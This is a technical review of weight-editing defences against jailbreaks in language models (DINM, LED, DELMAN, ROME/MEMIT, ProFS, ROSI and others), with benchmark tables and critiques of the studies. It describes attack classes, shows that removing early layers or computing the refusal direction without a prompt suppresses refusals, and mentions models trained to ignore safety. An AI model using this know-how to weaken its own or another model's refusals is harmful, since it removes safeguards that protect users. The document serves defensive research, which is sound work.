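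They scored, out of 100, how similar in meaning the model's answers to such instructions were before and after a DINM edit. Both versions of the model received the safety instruction. They also scored the fluency of the answers.

| Model | Safe answers to unfamiliar harmful inputs, unedited | Safe answers to unfamiliar harmful inputs, DINM | Similarity of harmless answers, DINM | Fluency, unedited | Fluency, DINM |
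|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 33.0% | 99.4% | 3.9 | 7.89 | 1.20 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 43.5% | 86.7% | 13.6 | 7.66 | 3.43 |
| Mistral Instruct, 7 billion | 20.6% | 74.0% | 66.2 | 7.41 | 6.69 |

The edited Llama 3 gave safe answers to 82.9% of the inputs used for the edits and 99.4% of unfamiliar inputs. But its answers to harmless instructions were far less fluent than the original answers and had almost nothing in common with them. The higher defence rate on unfamiliar inputs is another warning sign, because a model that had learned a refusal from an example should do at least as well on the example itself.

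On Mistral Instruct, DINM preserved much more of the model's ordinary behaviour but gave less protection. When only the question changed, the share of safe answers rose from 7.3% to 49.3%. DINM did not combine strong protection with ordinary behaviour close to the original on any of the three models.

Question-answering scores showed little of this damage. On Llama 3, the score fell only from 64.8 to 63.0, even though the edited model could barely answer an ordinary instruction. The small performance losses that Wang and colleagues measured on Llama 2 are therefore weak evidence that their edit preserved the model's ability to hold an ordinary conversation.

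ToxEdit, which Lu and colleagues propose instead, keeps the original W_V and trains a copy of it. A simple classifier uses the last token's hidden state to predict whether a request is harmful. The model uses the trained copy if the request is classified as harmful and the original matrix otherwise. The average defence rate on the four kinds of unfamiliar input was about 98% or higher on all three models, and the similarity of harmless answers was between 94.6 and 98.0.

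Removing the classifier, so that every input passed through the edited copy, reduced similarity on Llama 3 from 95.4 to 6.7 and raised the defence rates by less than two points. ToxEdit trains this copy without any constraint for harmless questions. DINM has such a constraint but scored no better on the same model, so its penalty on a small amount of harmless text seems to have protected very little beyond that text.

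ToxEdit's success depends on its classifier, which needs far more data than a single example. Lu and colleagues trained it on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, all from SafeEdit's training set. Without the training prompts that contained attacks, the share of safe answers to new questions inside new attacks fell from 98.7% to 74.4%. So the classifier does well on SafeEdit's test set partly because it was trained on similar attacks.

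### Removing layers to find out which ones refusals need

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, train different layers for a different reason. Their method, Layer-specific Editing (LED), first identifies the layers whose removal stops the model from refusing.

The search removes a run of consecutive layers, connects the remaining ones and gives the shortened model a harmful request that the full model refuses. If the shortened model still refuses, the search removes a longer run, up to half of the layers. When the shortened model produces a harmful answer, each layer in the removed run gets one count. The search repeats this for each starting layer and each request. A model with 32 layers has about 400 possible runs. The layers with the highest counts become the "safety layers".

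Zhao and colleagues tried this on two sizes of Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral with 100 AdvBench requests. All four models gave many more harmful answers without their safety layers. Most of these layers were early in the stack. For example, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 normally refused to explain how to steal goods in transit, but began its answer with "Sure" without seven of its early layers. Other removals produced nonsense, which the researchers did not count as harmful answers.

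They conclude that the early layers are crucial for recognising harmful requests. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that refusals depend on something these layers do. A later layer might recognise that a request is harmful, but only if the early layers have put its input in the right form. Removing the early layers would then prevent the refusal even if they played no part in recognising the harm.

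Another experiment in the same study gives some reason to prefer this reading. The researchers minimally edited each of 50 attack prompts to produce two other versions, a plain harmful request and a harmless one. They compared the hidden states of the three versions at each layer. All three were very similar up to about layer 10, but from layer 11 the harmless version differed clearly from the other two. If the early layers judged whether a request was harmful, one might expect the difference to appear there. This evidence is not decisive, because similar vectors can still differ in a small but important way.

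The hidden states of the attack version and the plain harmful version stayed similar through the middle layers and separated only in the late ones. Attack prompts therefore seem to take effect only in the late layers, after the model has processed the request much as it would a plain harmful one. This fits the 2025 finding that some attack prompts weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

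### Scoring the late layers

LED needs to know which layers are helping to produce the harmful answer, and it finds out by decoding their hidden states early. Normally, a model multiplies only the final hidden state by the matrix that gives each token in the vocabulary a score. LED applies the same matrix to the hidden state h_ℓ after every layer, which shows which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. Let v_ℓ be the list of scores at layer ℓ, and let t be the token with which the full model begins its harmful answer. The toxic score of the layer is

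T(h_ℓ) = v_ℓ(t) ÷ (the largest score in v_ℓ)

Suppose the full model begins with "Sure", and one layer gives "Sorry" a score of 0.6 and "Sure" a score of 0.4. The toxic score of that layer is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. LED treats a layer as toxic if its average score over many attack prompts is above 0.5. This rule is strict, because the layer in the example counts as toxic even though it gives "Sorry" a higher score than "Sure". If the model picks its highest-scoring token, t is that token, so the last layer always scores 1.

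The printed algorithm uses a slightly different rule, which compares the best refusal token with the best token of any kind and marks a layer as toxic if the ratio is below 0.5. A layer that favoured an irrelevant word would be toxic under this rule but not under the formula above. In the experiments, LED used 500 attack prompts for this step and selected layers 29, 30 and 31 on both Llama 2 and Mistral, which are the last three layers when numbering starts from zero.

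### Training early layers to change late ones

After finding the toxic layers, LED trains the early safety layers and a few middle layers that had little role in refusals, to involve more of the model in the defence. It leaves the toxic layers' weights unchanged. Zhao and colleagues argue that nobody could remove all the harmful knowledge from those layers, because nobody can list every attack prompt that would bring it out.

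For a plain harmful request x, a refusal r and a toxic layer t, the loss is

L_t = −log P_W′(r | x, h_t)

This is the safety loss, except that the probability comes from decoding the hidden state at layer t. LED computes the state that layer t would need to decode to the refusal, then updates the weights of each chosen layer to bring the model closer to that state. It repeats this for every toxic layer.

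Ordinary fine-tuning requires only that the model's final output be a refusal, which a small correction near the end of the model could achieve. LED also requires layers 29 and 30 to decode to the refusal. A correction in the last layer cannot meet this requirement, so training has to change how the model processes the request in earlier layers.

Zhao and colleagues trained on 200 harmful requests from a 2023 competition, each paired with a safe response and none placed inside an attack prompt. They present training without attack prompts as an advantage over fine-tuning, although LED still needs such prompts to identify the toxic layers. They trained layers 2 to 6 and 13 to 15 of Mistral, and layers 4 to 6 and 13 to 15 of Llama 2.

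### LED, a safety prompt and ordinary fine-tuning

The main test applied five classes of attack to AdvBench requests. The attack success rates on Mistral were:

| Input to Mistral, 7 billion | No defence | Safety prompt | LoRA | LED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 64.8% | 3.3% | 32.1% | 0% |
| Optimised strings | 100% | 84.8% | 34.2% | 10.9% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 85.0% | 53.8% | 34.6% | 8.1% |
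| Readable prompts found by a search | 100% | 77.8% | 58.8% | 11.2% |
| Automatic variations on human-written prompts | 100% | 71.2% | 39.6% | 13.4% |
| Fictional scenarios | 100% | 100% | 71.0% | 13.1% |

Zhao and colleagues call the safety prompt Self-Reminder, but it is a general system prompt that asks for helpful answers without harmful content. It lacks the second reminder after the user's message. That reminder was the less effective of the two on ChatGPT, so its absence probably does not explain the whole result.

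The safety prompt stopped almost all harmful answers to plain requests, which shows that Mistral could refuse when told to. The safety prompt was much less effective when an attack prompt gave the model a competing instruction. It cut the average success rate of the five attacks only from 97.0% to 77.5%, while LED cut it to 11.3%. On Llama 2, which has more safety training, the safety prompt cut the rate from 20.8% to 15.2%, and LED cut it to 0.4%.

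As in the SafeEdit comparison, training chosen layers protected Mistral far better than a reminder did. But the two studies' results differ on how well a reminder handles plain harmful requests to Mistral. The studies used different requests and judges, so one study's figures cannot be used to correct the other's.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a common form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. In the table, it used the same 200 requests as LED, but its loss covered only the final output. Restricting LoRA to the safety layers significantly improved its results against only one attack, which suggests that finding the layers is not enough. A larger training set helped LoRA considerably, but LED still did better. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this is because LED sets targets at several layers. Another possibility is that changing the full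 weights allows larger changes than LoRA does.

LED's lead over SafeDecoding, the strongest rival, was smaller. SafeDecoding raises the probability of refusal tokens as the model generates its answer. It reduced the average attack success rate to 15.8% on Mistral and 1.2% on Llama 2, but scored somewhat lower than LED for ordinary conversation.

On MT-Bench, LED reduced Mistral's score from 7.26 to 7.08 and Llama 2's from 6.55 to 6.48. On Just-Eval, Mistral's average rating fell from 3.44 to 3.28 out of 5, while Llama 2's stayed at 3.17. These drops are small, given that LED's loss function has no term for harmless requests. However, neither test focuses on harmless questions that sound harmful.

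The results may also depend on the test set and the implementation, since a reimplementation in *DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) gave weaker protection on unfamiliar datasets.

### Whether the choice of layer matters

Zhao and colleagues repeated the edit on Mistral with different layers. The averages below cover four of the five attacks, all except optimised strings.

| Layers edited | Average attack success rate | MT-Bench score |
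|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 20.8% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 25.5% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 86.8% | 7.04 |
| 2 to 9 | 8.6% | 6.64 |
| 2 to 6 and 13 to 15 | 11.5% | 7.08 |
| 2 to 6 and 26 to 28 | 24.4% | 6.78 |

A single edit at layer 4 or 13 prevented most harmful answers, while one at layer 26 prevented few. This is probably because an early edit can influence everything the later layers do, including how their attention moves information between tokens, and only a few layers come after layer 26.

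It is less clear that LED works because of its search for safety layers. Layer 13 was not among Mistral's five safety layers, yet editing it alone gave almost as much protection as editing layer 4 and did less harm to ordinary conversation. Editing only early layers, from 2 to 9, gave the lowest attack success rate but also the lowest MT-Bench score. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low score to the model becoming too sensitive to harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Editing middle layers in place of three of those early ones recovered most of the lost score but raised the attack success rate by about 3 points. Choosing a few layers from the first half of the model without a search might have worked nearly as well.

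Editing layers 2 to 6 together with late layers 26 to 28 let attacks succeed more often than editing layer 4 alone. During training, the late layers may learn to produce the refusals directly, leaving less for the early layers to correct. This would work on plain requests like those in the training data but fail on attack prompts, which mainly disturb the late layers.

Research on editing facts had already shown that the layers where a model holds information are not necessarily the best ones to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined causal tracing, a method for finding the layers that carry a fact through the model. The results did not indicate which layers to edit, because a change elsewhere could override the information. The same may be true of refusals. Removing layers shows which ones a refusal depends on, and the distance that DINM measures shows where safe and unsafe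 answers diverge, but neither directly measures how well editing a given layer will work.

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested candidate layers more directly on Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, a newer and larger model, by training 16 of its 48 layers at a time on safe answers. Layers 17 to 32 gave a better balance between safety and reasoning than layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40. Training only those middle layers gave the same performance on mathematics and science questions as training every layer, and only slightly worse performance on programming. This supports LED's inclusion of middle layers more than its emphasis on early ones, although the two experiments used different models and training methods.

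Training late layers directly has had mixed results. Layer-AdvPatcher, by Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025), also scores late layers as toxic, but trains those layers themselves to unlearn harmful answers. Its success varied between attacks on Mistral and Llama 2. DINM edits the layer where safe and unsafe answers differ most. Its strong scores on SafeEdit are not clear evidence that late edits work well, because DINM also adds an instruction to every query, which accounts for part of its protection, and the scores may include degenerate text. A fair test would apply the losses of both methods to the same early, middle and late layers, with the same prompt, and count broken answers as failures.

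## Calculating a weight change from a target response

DINM and LED both train weights step by step until refusals become likely. If the input vector to the second matrix of an MLP block and the desired output vector are known, linear algebra gives the required change to the matrix directly. Researchers first derived such formulas to correct facts stored in models, and later adapted them to produce refusals.

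### Editing facts with ROME and MEMIT

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single fact in a model, such as making it place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves such facts. Adding noise to the tokens of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the original hidden states one at a time. Restoring the state at layer 15 for the last token of the name brought back 8.7 points, and the MLP blocks were responsible for most of the effect.

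ROME therefore treats the second matrix of a middle MLP block as a memory for facts. The editing papers write vectors as columns, so the block's output for a token is Wk. Here W is the second matrix (W_V, transposed) and k is the list of coefficients for that token. They call the whole list k the key and the output v = Wk the value, whereas Geva and colleagues used "key" for the pattern behind a single coefficient. An edit has three steps:

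1. Find the key k*. Run the model on about 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name, and average the coefficients at the last token of the name.
2. Find the value v*. Use gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. A KL penalty keeps the way the model continues "[subject] is a" close to the original.
3. Change W so that W′k* = v*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

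Gradient descent in the second step adjusts only a vector. The weights change in the third step, which has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)

The matrix C is the sum of kkᵀ over keys k from ordinary text, in this case Wikipedia. It shows the directions in which these keys tend to have large components, and the formula reduces the weight change along those directions.

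ROME inserts one fact at a time. For thousands of facts, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) developed MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Put the new keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the desired values as the columns of V. The errors to correct are then R = V − WK. MEMIT looks for the change Δ that minimises

Σ ‖Δk‖² over the old keys + ‖ΔK − R‖²

The first part penalises changes to old outputs, and the second penalises any remaining error on the new ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ(C + KKᵀ) = RKᵀ, so the edited matrix is

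W′ = W + R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME enforces the new pair exactly, while MEMIT minimises the pair's squared error along with the others. MEMIT estimates C by multiplying the average of kkᵀ by a number, typically 15,000, as though the matrix already stored that many ordinary keys. It also spreads the change over several layers so that no single matrix changes much.

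After MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts into the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% of the time when the question was reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME instead, the model gave the new answer 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

### A worked example in two dimensions

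Suppose that W and C are both the identity matrix, so the unedited block returns every key unchanged. The edit should send the key (1, 0) to the value (0, 1). The error is R = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). C + KKᵀ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its inverse has 0.5 and 1. The MEMIT formula then gives a matrix W′ with rows (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1). Its effect on three keys, with ROME's for comparison, is:

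| Key | Original output | Output after MEMIT | Output after ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), no overlap | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), partial overlap | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 1.1) | (0, 1.4) |

MEMIT moves the edited key's output only halfway to its target, because C gives the old output as much weight as the new one. ROME moves it all the way, but also shifts the overlapping key's output twice as far as MEMIT does.

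For an edit with one key k, the MEMIT formula shifts the output for any other key q by

R × (kᵀC⁻¹q) ÷ (1 + kᵀC⁻¹k)

The quantity kᵀC⁻¹q measures how much the two keys overlap. It is 0.6 for the third key, so the shift is 0.3 × R = (−0.3, 0.3). This shift is useful generalisation if the key comes from an unfamiliar harmful request, but a side effect if it comes from a question about how to check whether a painting was stolen. The matrix receives only the key, so it produces the same shift in both cases.

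C can reduce side effects, but it can also weaken the edit. If ordinary text used the first direction nine times as heavily, the first diagonal entry of C would be 9, and the edit would move the key (1, 0) only to (0.9, 0.1). An edit tied to vectors that are common in ordinary text therefore has to be either weak or disruptive.

### Finding a key for a harmful request

ROME and MEMIT take their keys from the subject's name, but harmful requests often don't name a subject. A request for help selling stolen art, for example, is harmful because it combines selling with theft. Wang, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in DINM by comparing whole answers, while other editing methods use a substitute for the subject. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applied ROME to the last token of the phrase describing the action.

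DELMAN, the 2025 method of Wang, Weng and colleagues, uses harmful words as substitutes for the subject. The name stands for Dynamic Editing for LLMs Jailbreak Defense. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads each harmful request and extracts the word or phrase that contributes most to the harm.
2. GPT-4 writes five sentences of 15 to 30 words that each contain the extracted word once.
3. The edited model reads these sentences, and the average of its coefficients at the word becomes the key.
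4. Gradient descent finds a value that makes a fixed refusal likely when it replaces the block's output at that word.
5. The MEMIT formula inserts all the keys and values together.

For a harmful request x containing the word t, a refusal r and the question q_t, "What is t?", the fourth step minimises

−log P(r | x, v) + λ × KL( P(· | q_t, v) ‖ P(· | q_t) )

where v is the candidate value. The first part is the safety loss again, and the second keeps the answer to the harmless question steady. Wang, Weng and colleagues set λ to 0.0625. They used one refusal for every request, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that."

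The second part can protect harmless uses of a word only indirectly. The key for "stolen art" is likely to be similar in a request to sell it and in a question about what it is, so the edited block adds similar vectors in both. Later layers have to combine that vector with the rest of the sentence to produce a refusal for the request and a definition for the question. The search for v is meant to find a vector that allows this, but it tests candidates only on questions of the form "What is t?". The sentences in the second step make the task harder. GPT-4 was instructed to keep them free of harmful content, so the averaged keys represent harmful words in mostly harmless contexts.

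### DELMAN's results

Wang, Weng and colleagues edited layers 7 and 8 of two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna, using 200 HarmBench requests. They then tested both models on those requests and on 100 each from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct. The attacks were of three classes: optimised strings, readable prompts found by a search, and rewriting by a second model. Averaged over the attacks, the success rates were:

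| Model and test requests | No defence | LoRA | SafeDecoding | LED | DELMAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, HarmBench | 80.3% | 29.3% | 13.3% | 6.0% | 8.3% |
| Vicuna, other three sets | 82.7% | 21.1% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 2, HarmBench | 22.3% | 5.3% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2, other three sets | 23.4% | 9.7% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.1% |

DELMAN protected both models about as well on new requests as on the ones used for the edit. Wang, Weng and colleagues conclude that LED, by contrast, generalises poorly to unseen datasets. On Vicuna, the evidence for this is largely one result, a 34% success rate for optimised strings on JailbreakBench, and DELMAN also had its worst result, 17%, on that test. Without that test, success rates on the other sets average 6.8% for LED and 4.9% for DELMAN, a small difference for sets of 100 requests.

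The study does not test a safety prompt as a separate defence, although a prompt would require the fewest resources of any alternative. All the Llama 2 runs, including those labelled as undefended, used Meta's default safety prompt, so the near-zero rates on Llama 2 do not show how well the edit would work without it. Vicuna was prompted only to give helpful, detailed and polite answers, so its results are better evidence for the edit itself.

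Wang, Weng and colleagues also built edits from one HarmBench category at a time and tested each edited model on all six. Protection often carried over to other categories. For example, an edit built from chemical and biological requests also reduced harmful answers about misinformation. When the researchers plotted the keys of harmful words in two dimensions, the categories overlapped substantially. The formula predicts this pattern, though keys that overlap in the plot may still differ in the thousands of dimensions it leaves out.

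A control experiment on Llama 2 suggests that the overlap extends well beyond harmful words. The researchers repeated the edit using the third-to-last word of each request, whatever it was, in place of the harmful word. Optimised strings then succeeded 1% to 3% of the time on the four test sets, compared with 0% to 1% after the normal edit and 39% to 46% without one. The control edit reduced conversation quality more, lowering the MT-Bench score from 6.89 to 5.09, compared with 6.31 after the normal edit.

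So choosing harmful words hardly mattered for stopping this attack, but it did limit the damage. Wang, Weng and colleagues attribute the damage to ordinary words appearing in many harmless questions. This could also explain the protection, since an edit that acts on common words will act on almost any request. The protection from ordinary words is also a reason to doubt that DELMAN works mainly by linking particular harmful words to refusals.

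Operators would want to add edits as they discover new attacks. In two trials on Llama 2, the researchers made four successive edits, each based on one harm category from a different test set. Optimised strings then succeeded 0% to 10% of the time across the four sets. A single edit with all 200 HarmBench requests did better, but it used more data. Categories edited early stayed protected after later edits, and MT-Bench scores were slightly higher than after the single edit. Four edits are too few to show how the method would perform over months of patching. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that long series of MEMIT edits increasingly disturb other facts.

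On ordinary tasks, DELMAN changed six of seven scores by less than 0.02 on both models. Vicuna's MT-Bench score rose from 6.77 to 6.84, while Llama 2's fell by 0.58. The task scores need some caution, because the table lists the unedited Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as 0.977, but Lyu and colleagues found that the same model solved at most 20% of them before fine-tuning. The table also appears to swap LoRA's task scores between the two models, since each set is close to the other model's unedited scores.

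None of these tests includes harmless questions that use the edited words, such as how museums trace stolen paintings. This is the most important missing test because the method attaches refusals to words.

*EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extended DELMAN to models that also read images. Finding a key in an image is harder than picking a word, because the harm may lie in a line of printed text or be spread across the whole scene. EVA selects the parts of the image that convey the harmful intent and uses their vectors as keys. The best layers to edit were the same as in the underlying language model.

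### How much does LED cost?

The DELMAN study and the original LED study disagree about how much LED harms ordinary conversation. Their MT-Bench scores were:

| Study and model | Unedited | After LED |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Mistral | 7.26 | 7.08 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Llama 2 | 6.55 | 6.48 |
| Wang, Weng and colleagues, Llama 2 | 6.89 | 5.80 |
| Wang, Weng and colleagues, Vicuna | 6.77 | 3.70 |

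Zhao and colleagues did not report conversation scores for Vicuna, so their study does not directly contradict the largest drop. Vicuna may be a harder case, since teaching it to refuse could require larger weight changes. But Mistral, which also had little safety training, lost only 0.18 points.

The Llama 2 results are easier to compare because both studies used the 7-billion-parameter version and trained the same six layers. The model lost 0.07 points in one study and 1.09 in the other, so the choice of model cannot fully explain the difference. Wang, Weng and colleagues wrote their own version of LED, stating that no official code was available, although the LED paper links to a repository. They also trained on different requests, from HarmBench, with refusals written by GPT-4. Too high a learning rate could cause this kind of drop, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival method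 than their own.

The system prompt may also have contributed. Wang, Weng and colleagues kept Meta's safety prompt in place on Llama 2, while Zhao and colleagues used no system prompt for their undefended model. A model newly trained to refuse might refuse more ordinary questions when a prompt also stresses safety. This would not explain the result on Vicuna, which had no safety prompt.

The drop on Vicuna hardly showed in the seven task scores, where LED stayed within about 0.03 of the unedited model. DINM had the same pattern on Llama 3. The score of 3.70 shows that a plausible implementation of LED can seriously harm a model, but not that the method always does. Running the original code on Vicuna would help to determine whether the harm comes from the method or the implementation.

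### Projecting out toxic directions

Unlike DELMAN, which needs a key for each harmful word, ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) uses no keys and restricts what the matrix can output. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a way to reduce toxic language, such as insults and obscenities, in a model's continuations of text.

The method starts from pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. At each layer to be edited, let the rows of X⁺ be the hidden states for the toxic sentences and the rows of X⁻ those for the non-toxic ones. Let μ be the average of the non-toxic rows. ProFS then does three things:

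1. It subtracts the two matrices and removes the direction of μ from the result: T = (X⁺ − X⁻)(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²).
2. It applies singular value decomposition, which finds the directions v_1, v_2, … that account for most of T, and combines the first few into a projection: P = Σ v_i v_iᵀ.
3. It removes these directions from the output of the second MLP matrix: W′ = (I − P)W.

In the two-dimensional example, removing the direction (1, 0) would map the key (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), and the first number of the output would be zero for every key. The MEMIT edit did not affect keys without overlap, but a projection affects any input that previously produced an output with a component in the removed direction.

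Removing μ in the first step protects ordinary language, because μ's direction corresponds to commas, "the" and other frequent tokens. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped this step on GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the toxicity score fell from 48.0% to 9.9%, but perplexity rose from 29.7 to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense. With the step, toxicity fell to 26.8% and perplexity rose only to 32.5.

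The researchers compared ProFS with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method that raises the probability of the preferred text in each pair relative to the rejected one. With 2,000 pairs, DPO reduced toxicity on the same model to about 36%, a smaller reduction than ProFS achieved with 500. Applying ProFS to four models of 6 to 7 billion parameters changed their average scores on seven ordinary tasks by less than a point.

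ProFS also tolerates mislabelled data. Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the sign of its row in the difference matrix, which does not change the directions the decomposition finds. When half the labels were wrong, toxicity after the ProFS edit stayed almost the same, while DPO's results got worse. Uppaal and colleagues show that, in a simplified model, the first step of DPO also relies on differences between toxic and non-toxic hidden states. DPO averages out the noise in these differences, which requires more examples, whereas ProFS filters it out by keeping only the strongest directions.

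These results are weak evidence of how the edited model would handle harmful requests. On GPT-2, the two strongest directions corresponded mainly to swear words and insults. Removing them would not stop a model from politely explaining how to sell a stolen painting. In a broader test on Mistral, GPT-4o mini preferred the edited model's answers to the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO, but this test measured general preferences rather than refusals under attack.

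### Strengthening the refusal direction

Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI) adds a direction to the weights. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) collected hidden states for 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the safety direction ŝ. They chose the layer whose direction produced the most refusals of harmful requests while barely changing answers to harmless ones. They then changed the matrices that write to the hidden state, in attention as well as in the MLP blocks:

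W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength of the edit. For an input x, the edit shifts the matrix's output by α(w̄ · x) in the direction ŝ. The product w̄ · x is the average of the entries of the original output Wx, which has no obvious connection to harm. In the two-dimensional example, with ŝ = (0, 1) and α = 1, the outputs for the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) both shift by 0.5 in the direction ŝ. If the edit shifts the outputs for harmful and harmless requests by similar amounts, it will lower the refusal threshold without improving discriminability.

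Abu Shairah and colleagues tested nine models with ordinary safety training on 550 plain harmful requests and 512 harmless instructions. They also used several collections of attack prompts, including WildJailbreak. Four of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmless requests answered, before and after | WildJailbreak attack success, before and after |
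|---|---|---|---|
| Yi, 6 billion | 81.3%, 99.5% | 99.6%, 97.7% | 89.4%, 44.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 79.5%, 92.7% | 99.2%, 95.9% | 18.7%, 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 98.2%, 99.1% | 99.6%, 99.6% | 14.8%, 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 98.9%, 100% | 100%, 99.4% | 81.2%, 43.9% |

For the small Llama, these rates match the prediction. Its d′ stays at about 3.2 while c falls from 0.8 to 0.1. For Yi, c also falls, from 0.9 to −0.3, but d′ rises from about 3.5 to 4.6, so the edit seems to have improved accuracy too. However, estimates of d′ and c are unstable when the rates are this close to 0% and 100%. The harmless instructions came from Alpaca, a general collection, and include few of the suspicious-sounding questions that would reveal a lower threshold. Most scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than a point or two, and the largest loss was 4.4 points, on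 one test for the smallest model.

Two studies support the use of a single refusal direction. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) found that adding one to the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B preserved the model's ability better than boosting a few narrower refusal features by an equivalent amount. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) found that, in a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on medical data, injecting the original model's refusal direction into one layer's weights reduced the success rate of optimised attack strings from 31% to 4%.

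ROSI can also copy part of the effect of a safety prompt into the weights. The Dolphin models are versions of open models whose makers trained them to ignore safety, so their hidden states barely separate harmful from harmless requests. Abu Shairah and colleagues added a system prompt telling the models to reject harmful requests, computed ŝ with the prompt in place, edited the weights and then removed the prompt. The 3-billion-parameter Dolphin version of Qwen2.5 then refused 86.0% of plain harmful requests, up from 50.0%. When they computed ŝ without the prompt, the edit lowered that model's refusal rate to 33.6%.

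The Dolphin version of Llama 3.1 went from 65.8% to 100% and still answered every harmless instruction. But the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell only from 94.0% to 82.8%, and the researchers advise against relying on ROSI alone to stop attack prompts. They did not test the Dolphin models with the safety prompt left in place, so it is unclear whether the edit is better than the prompt that supplied its direction.

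## Rescaling weights that respond to harmful instructions

*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) is the first editing study described in this report to test a prompt, an edit and the two together on the same inputs. It examines inputs that explicitly order the model to lie or to give sexist answers. Such an order may come from a document that the model retrieves or from whoever writes the system prompt, who could also leave out a safety prompt.

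### How the method chooses weights

The method needs two sets of prompts with the same content but opposite instructions. For lying, set F contains instructions to answer 25 general-knowledge questions falsely, such as "What is the capital of France?", and set T contains instructions to answer the same questions truthfully. A program records the vectors that enter each attention and MLP matrix as the model processes each prompt.

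Input channel j is the j-th number in the vector that a matrix receives, and it affects the output only through column j of that matrix. Its activity on a prompt is the square root of the sum of its squared values over all the tokens. Let n_F be the channel's average activity over set F, and n_T its average over set T. The contrast of the channel is

c_j = v × n_F − (1 − v) × n_T, with v = r / (1 + r)

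This is positive only when n_F is more than 1/r times n_T. For lying, r is 0.37, so a channel has to be more than about 2.7 times as active when the model is instructed to lie as when it is instructed to tell the truth.

For a channel with n_F = 6 and n_T = 2, setting r = 0.37 gives v = 0.27 and a contrast of 0.27 × 6 − 0.73 × 2 = 0.16. The channel passes because it is three times as active under the bad instruction. If n_T were 2.5, the contrast would be −0.20.

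Each weight then gets the score |W_ij| × c_j. In this channel, a weight of −0.5 scores 0.08 and a weight of 0.1 scores 0.016. The method selects the 4% of weights with the highest scores in each matrix and multiplies them by 1 + α. An α between −1 and 0 shrinks the selected weights, −1 sets them to zero, and anything lower reverses their sign. With α = −1.25, a selected weight of −0.5 becomes 0.125.

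Very few of these weights contribute much to the edit's effect. Only 0.1% to 0.8% of all weights are in channels with a positive contrast, and most of the other selected weights are close to zero. On one of the lying tests below, editing only the weights with positive scores gave 85.0% honest answers, the same as the full edit, while editing only the others gave 65.1%, close to the result for the unedited models.

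Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built similar edits from 200 pairs of prompts, and all the weights with positive scores were in the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks. Each input channel of an MLP block's output matrix is the coefficient of one key. In these blocks, the method therefore finds keys that respond much more strongly to orders to lie, and weakens the largest numbers in the values they retrieve.

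The scoring builds on *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to make models' answers more varied. It ranked weights by size and channel activity, then scaled up those near the top for creative prompts but not for uncreative ones. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested this set-difference rule against lying, using the same prompts and strengths as for their own rule. The rate of honest answers was 13.6 points lower than with their own rule, on average over four models. The two rules selected almost entirely different weights. One likely reason is that a large weight can rank near the top for both sets of prompts, so the set-difference rule excludes it even when its channel is much more active for one set.

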